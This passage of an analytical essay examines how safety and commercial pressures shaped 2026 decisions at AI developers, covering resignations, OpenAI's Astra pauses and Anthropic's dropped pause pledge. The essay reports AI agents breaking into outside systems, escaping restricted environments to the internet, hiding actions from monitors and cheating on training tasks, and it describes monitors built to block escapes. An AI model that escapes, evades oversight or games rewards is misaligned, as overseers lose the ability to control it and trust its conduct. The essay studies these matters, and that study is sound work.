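The engineer with the water-plant finding would probably be in a job the act covers. She would be safer writing to the attorney general than posting on social media, and safest if she could show that the flaw threatened harm on the scale the act calls catastrophic. A product engineer who noticed the same flaw might get no protection. The act would also have done little for the four people who resigned. Turner objected to a contract that may have been entirely lawful, Coxon had seen no compromise on safety, and Leike complained about priorities. Legal protection can't explain why they spoke, though some people around them probably stayed silent because they lacked it.

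Some staff fear losing influence more than money. For a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, consultants at Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of leading AI developers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports, citing one of the consultants, that many of those who shared concerns in private expected to lose their say in later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. That is a safety reason for staying silent, but also a convenient one, because silence lets them keep their jobs.

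### Staff who stay

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what he had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Newport reproduces the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In it, Hubinger wrote "I believe Anthropic is trying its best" and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Lichtenberg reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

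This is loyalty in Hirschman's sense, combined with voice. Senior managers would rarely speak frankly about risk in public if their company punished it, so the posts support what Field and colleagues' participants said about open discussion. The posts are weaker evidence that safety logic governs decisions, because Hubinger did not mention a release or a budget, and publicly admitting danger may even help a company that sells itself as the responsible one. Coxon had anticipated that suspicion and insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt".

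Belief in extreme danger can lead one person to resign and another to stay. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon told *WIRED* that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Someone who believes that has good reason to want careful people inside the leading companies. Coxon quit instead and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), urged others to rethink their work. An appeal to safety therefore doesn't predict whether a person will leave or stay, which is a weakness in using logics to explain individual conduct.

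As a senior leader, Hassabis has also made the case for staying. Turner quotes him as saying that he wanted a seat "at the table" so that he could help decide safety questions when they arose. Turner replies, "What steering?" If Hassabis couldn't use that seat to get one binding restriction into a contract for military use, Turner sees little reason to expect one next time. He adds that when someone signs a pledge and stays after the company crosses the line it set, everyone learns to discount future pledges.

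The reply is strong on this contract, but one lost dispute doesn't show that a seat at the table is worthless. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and reports that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. If so, someone inside influenced a decision at least once, and the public learned of it only by chance. Nobody can observe what the Pentagon contract would have looked like without Hassabis, so both his defence and Turner's attack rest partly on guesswork.

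Andreas Kirsch's response fell between Hubinger's and Turner's. After the contract became known, Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he was "incredibly ashamed" to work there. Turner still described him as an employee weeks later. This is good evidence that public criticism didn't lead to immediate dismissal, at least for a senior person at Google, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a junior colleague on a temporary visa.

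### The people nobody hears from

When Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the Pentagon contract, the Android security director René Mayrhofer. More than 600 employees had signed the letter against classified contracts, so the vast majority of signatories stayed, as did nearly everyone else at a company of well over 100,000. Some who stayed probably supported the contract. Others may have opposed it but needed the salary or expected to do more good from inside. Still others may never have heard of it, since Google hadn't announced it internally.

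Public statements can't show how common a view is. A petition shows how many people signed, but not how many read it and declined. The number who sign also depends on what colleagues do. In November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit over Altman's dismissal, an employee who didn't sign might have stood out more than one who did.

A second filter is how much attention a post gets. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, Leike's 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the American public had turned against data centres by the autumn of 2026. He also warns that a large audience doesn't make a claim more credible. A sample of famous resignations would reflect what the public was ready to hear as well as what staff believed.

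These filters could also reverse a comparison between companies. If staff at one developer criticise launches freely and staff at another expect to lose their shares for doing so, the first company would produce more angry posts and the second might produce none. An observer who counted posts would then call the more open company the worse one. The count would also leave out objections that succeed. If a safety engineer asks for two more weeks and gets them, she has nothing to resign over and her colleagues have no reason to write a letter.

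A researcher could correct some of this by randomly sampling everyone who worked at a developer on a given date, including those who later left quietly, and asking each about the last disagreement over safety they witnessed. The developer would have to supply the staff list and waive confidentiality for the answers. Failing that, an outside body could hold exit interviews, which would at least include people who leave without posting anything, probably the majority of those who leave.

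## Company decisions in which safety and commerce met

Staff objections that succeed rarely appear in resignation letters, but they can show up in company decisions, such as delaying a release, stopping a training run or reassigning engineers. Outsiders can date such decisions and sometimes estimate their cost. Safety and commercial reasons both bore on four of them, two at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. Most of the record comes from the companies or from people who took part, so the stated reasons deserve more suspicion than the dates.

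### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive and takes him back

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but kept the nonprofit's board in control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. The directors had to put the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity ahead of those returns. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. Formally, OpenAI was a dominant organisation in Besharov and Smith's sense, because its mission took priority over commerce.

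On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no public example. Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter and said he regretted having voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

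There is little evidence that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 in a fight between safety and profit, though many people remember it that way. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety mattered indirectly, because directors can't oversee work they are misinformed about. Neither account is disinterested, since the new board commissioned the review and Toner was defending her own vote.

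In their letter, the employees also appealed to the mission, complaining that the directors had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with it. Almost nobody on the staff accepted this as a reason, though it arguably described the directors' duties fairly, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity needn't preserve any particular business.

The best rival explanation for the petition is that employees wanted to protect their equity. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft also promised to match their pay, so they risked less by threatening to leave. But someone with no shares could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision or reluctance to be one of the few who refused. If equity were the main cause, people with more shares to sell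 should have been more likely to sign, and to sign early. OpenAI has never published the figures needed to check this.

In practice OpenAI was a contested organisation that November. The directors had the legal right to settle the matter, but they depended on people who didn't recognise that right. They could not replace 700 researchers and engineers, whom Microsoft was ready to employ.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and removed its caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation still appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the directors must consider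 only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a Foundation safety committee can halt a release.

Investors now have a larger claim on the company's success, but the committee's power may be easier to use than the old board's power to dismiss a chief executive, because holding back one model for a month wouldn't put everybody's shares in doubt at once. The committee's weakness is that nearly all the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. A director who had approved a sales plan might have to disregard it when the committee discussed a launch.

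### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, once contained a promise that the engineer with the water-plant finding could have used. The company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

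Anthropic's main reason was that a developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because less careful developers then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, that governments had not acted, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest safeguards alone.

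These are safety reasons, at least in form, and they extend the earlier clause that made Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on its rivals'. But the pledge to pause lapses when a rival is close, which is when pausing would lose the most sales and commercial pressure is strongest. Amodei said in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months count as a significant lead, the condition for pausing would seldom hold.

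Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety practices, told *TIME* that if there were no fixed thresholds, risk could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Vaughan found this kind of drift at NASA even though the agency had formal limits, and staff without a written limit would find the drift harder to notice.

Under Anthropic's earlier rules, only the board could change the policy, and it had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the directors. There is little public record of what staff thought. Mrinank Sharma resigned two weeks before the new version of the policy took effect, but he never said publicly whether the two were connected.

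By its own reasoning, the company is an aligned organisation, because competing at the frontier serves safety. To its critics, it looks like a dominant one that removed a rule before the rule became expensive to follow. Managers can make the two logics more compatible by deleting a rule that sets them against each other, which reduces conflict without changing anyone's mind about risk.

Competition explains the change better than California's SB-53 does, and Anthropic openly attributes the change to competition. SB-53 may also have played a part, since a company that doubts it can keep a promise has a reason to withdraw it before the state can fine it for breaking it. But the maximum fine is trivial for Anthropic, and the damage to its reputation from publicly breaking the pledge would probably have been far worse.

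Anthropic still took precautions that cost it money after dropping the pledge. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. The delay ran from February to June, so it began at about the time Anthropic withdrew the pledge. A reader relying only on the new text would not have predicted it.

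### OpenAI pauses training and restricts Astra

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a security test. Over the next ten weeks OpenAI stopped or slowed its work on new models several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for a model called Astra |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and slowed its development and release |
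| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | Put Astra in its highest category of cyber risk and limited access to the most advanced abilities |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |

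The 7 August decision is the most interesting of these for a theory of logics. OpenAI stated that Astra had played no part in the break-in. The schedule changed because of test results from the preceding few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the highest level of risk. If safety logic governs the release, one would expect the date to move with test results. But the tests came less than a month after the break-in, when everyone at OpenAI had good reason to take a bad result seriously.

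OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's precautions: criminals might use the model to attack well-protected systems, and the model might take actions nobody had authorised. The second danger exists during training as well as after release, which is why OpenAI stopped training runs rather than only postponing a launch. OpenAI also said on 18 August that many workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work would move first. That order put research on control ahead of research on capability, at least for a while.

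OpenAI then tested whether it had met its own conditions. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests built to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, the older model tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The results are encouraging, though OpenAI wrote the tests, set the standard and decided it had passed.

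Three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The August precautions had therefore left a gap, though OpenAI says it contained the incident. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. Outside reviewers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had also found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. They hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI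 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

It is hard to tell from outside who had the authority to do all this. OpenAI writes "we" throughout *Path to Astra* and doesn't mention the nonprofit's safety committee. Its framework leaves such decisions to company leaders, whom the board can overrule. Staff seem to have had more influence on GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI shelved it because of safety concerns its researchers had raised. That is one line in a news timeline, but if it is accurate, specialists stopped a planned product by objecting to it, which none of the ethics workers quoted by Ali and colleagues reported doing.

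The contested type fits OpenAI best in this period, because neither logic won consistently. Astra went on sale with restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not. Several senior safety people had left by August, including the head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), though people leave for many reasons. In the same article, Toner called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because they have to.

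"Because they have to" is also the main rival explanation. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers faces lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Members of Congress were already calling for action, and Representative Lieu's office was publicising a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay on its own initiative, but a cautious legal department might have advised that as readily as a safety team. Liability explains the first pause well but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because that model had not yet harmed any outsider. By then, though, the company knew the consequences an incident would have.

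### Three dismissals

At about the time training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns were not a reason for the firings.

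According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues that new designs might speed up progress while making models harder to understand. Many models now write out their reasoning in words people can read, and the three wanted to preserve that.

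Their case sets the community strand of safety logic against a corporate logic that treats a worrying fact about a model's design as a trade secret. There may also be a safety reason to keep it secret, since a careless rival could use the design. Anthropic set a similar limit that autumn when it gave METR's staff access to its offices and internal tools but told employees not to share model architectures.

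An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or a complaint. The company's explanation would look weak if it had only warned employees who passed comparable secrets to, say, a friend at an investment firm. The dismissals may discourage colleagues whichever account is true, because an engineer who isn't sure why her colleagues lost their jobs has reason to avoid everything they did, including things the company says it welcomes.

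### Anthropic pauses risky training and moves its engineers

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work months before it paused some training, but press reports in early September 2026 presented the two measures together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of the transfer to early April. The pause followed the company's discovery in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests.

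The spring measures responded to problems in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. A badly designed task lets the model earn the reward by cheating. In February, Anthropic noticed this while training a version of Mythos and went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, discarding everything the model had learned since. By April, the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them, so it froze changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and required each repaired task to pass a new review.

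Also in April, the security team led a company-wide effort to protect Anthropic's systems. The effort took precedence over other work, including research. Besides the 150 product engineers, some researchers moved from training models to working on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet fixed exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

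If this account is accurate, security specialists had unusual authority. They could take staff off revenue-generating work for months, and managers couldn't take them back just because a launch was near. Executives presumably agreed to the plan, so the authority was still corporate, but the specialists set the terms. The exit criteria also resemble a kind of safety threshold that hardly any published framework contains.

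After the July discovery, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It used the time to build a monitor that blocks escape attempts by models. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some risky tasks still awaited human review. The company conceded that its spring effort had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. It also reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use.

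That last detail resembles the experience of Vaughan's engineers. A reviewer who sees many warnings, most of them harmless, learns to expect a harmless explanation. This can happen even if nobody wants a faster launch, but reviewers have little time to question their own judgment when a company produces tasks faster than it can check them.

Anthropic's spring measures fit the aligned type, because the strongest safety and commercial reasons both supported them. Thieves who stole a powerful model could use it for attacks, and they would also have the company's most valuable property. The commercial interest in preventing theft is therefore the main rival to safety as an explanation for the transfer of engineers. It explains the month-long freeze less well, because the freeze slowed the company's own training and did not prevent theft, though customers also dislike models that cheat.

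Concern for its reputation could explain why Anthropic announced the measures better than why it took them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had not previously disclosed that it slowed parts of its work after the July incidents. OpenAI had publicised its own pause two weeks earlier. Metcalf and colleagues found that technology companies copy one another's responses to scandal, and by September Anthropic's silence might have looked like indifference.

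### Did it take an incident?

The four cases differ in what came before them and in who had the power to decide.

| Decision | What preceded it | Who decided | Closest type | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses and reinstates Altman | Distrust between directors and Altman | The board, until staff and Microsoft resisted | Contested | Employees' equity |
| Anthropic drops its pledge | Close competition, and no law binding its rivals | Executives and board | Aligned or dominant, depending on whose account one believes | Competition for sales |
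| OpenAI pauses training and restricts Astra | A break-in, an alarming test and an escape | Company leaders, with pressure from researchers | Contested | Liability and reputation |
| Anthropic pauses training and moves engineers | Faults in training, then unauthorised access | Security team and executives | Aligned | Protecting its models from theft |

Safety reasons changed what the company did in 2026 in both cases that followed a public incident. In the other two cases, with no prior incident, the directors lost their jobs and a safety promise disappeared. Four cases chosen because they were famous can't establish that safety prevails only after a public incident, and Anthropic's April measures already contradict that rule in its simplest form. Anthropic took them before any outsider had been harmed, although it had seen warning signs in its own training.

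Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is a better test. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had pushed back pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if progress was insufficient by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

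If Anthropic had taken this step a year earlier, it would be strong evidence that safety logic can lead a company to act without an incident. But by November several developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations, so the lack of a specific trigger is weaker evidence. The timing raises another doubt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, because slower progress could cost the company revenue. Anthropic made its stock-market debut on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and eleven days later Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure.

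The blogger suspects opportunism, but an honest company would also describe a delay in both ways if it cost shareholders money and benefited everyone else. The prospectus also makes the delay more credible, since a false statement there could bring legal trouble. But outsiders still can't check the schedule, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining and the company decides when its security is good enough.

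Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay because, as the blogger concedes, index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The company also kept releasing products, with new models in September and again ten days before the listing. The delay affected a model that customers would not have seen for months. This is a segmenting arrangement, in which commercial concerns govern this quarter's sales and safety concerns have more influence over next year's training.

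In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that caution and commerce can support each other. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then often take an interest in the practice, so competition for staff can spread safety measures even where competition for customers doesn't. He admits that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the race.

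thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. A researcher who wanted to know which logic governs the company would have to sort its decisions into those groups before counting the delays as evidence.

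Whether six weeks is long depends on the comparison. Amodei calls it substantial in a race where American rivals are a few months apart. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports Lifland's sense that six weeks is comparatively short. If that pace continued for a year, a company that lost six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

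### Lasting routines and borrowed engineers

After a pause ends, the people who argued for it have to argue again next time unless something else has changed. OpenAI changed its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that its new tools alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and stop the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Staff therefore don't need the courage to stop the work themselves, and anyone who wants to continue has to justify it. The engineer in Ali and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, had to ask a product team for a delay.

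Anthropic's fresh review of every repaired training task and the monitor that blocks escapes work in a similar way. Both are integrated into core work, which Sarkar and Faik treat as a sign that a second logic really guides decisions. They have existed for only months, so they don't yet meet the test of durability. Such routines can also decay if monitors raise too many false alarms and staff start to clear alerts without reading them, much as Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed warnings about its training tasks.

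Staffing has changed less permanently. The 150 product engineers were on loan, and most of their teams met the exit criteria within a few months. Anthropic began another transfer in November. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Two transfers in one year could mean that the company responds quickly when safety work falls behind, or that its ordinary budget leaves that work understaffed, so it needs a campaign every few months. Counting permanent jobs in safety and product work each year would help show which is true.

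The new routines mostly protect against a model that escapes or attacks during training and testing. They would do less for the engineer with the water-plant finding, because she hasn't seen an escape and no monitor will stop the launch. Neither company's account of its 2026 reforms includes a rule that gives someone in her position two more weeks. She would still have to persuade the head of product, though after that summer she could point to the consequences of a missed warning.
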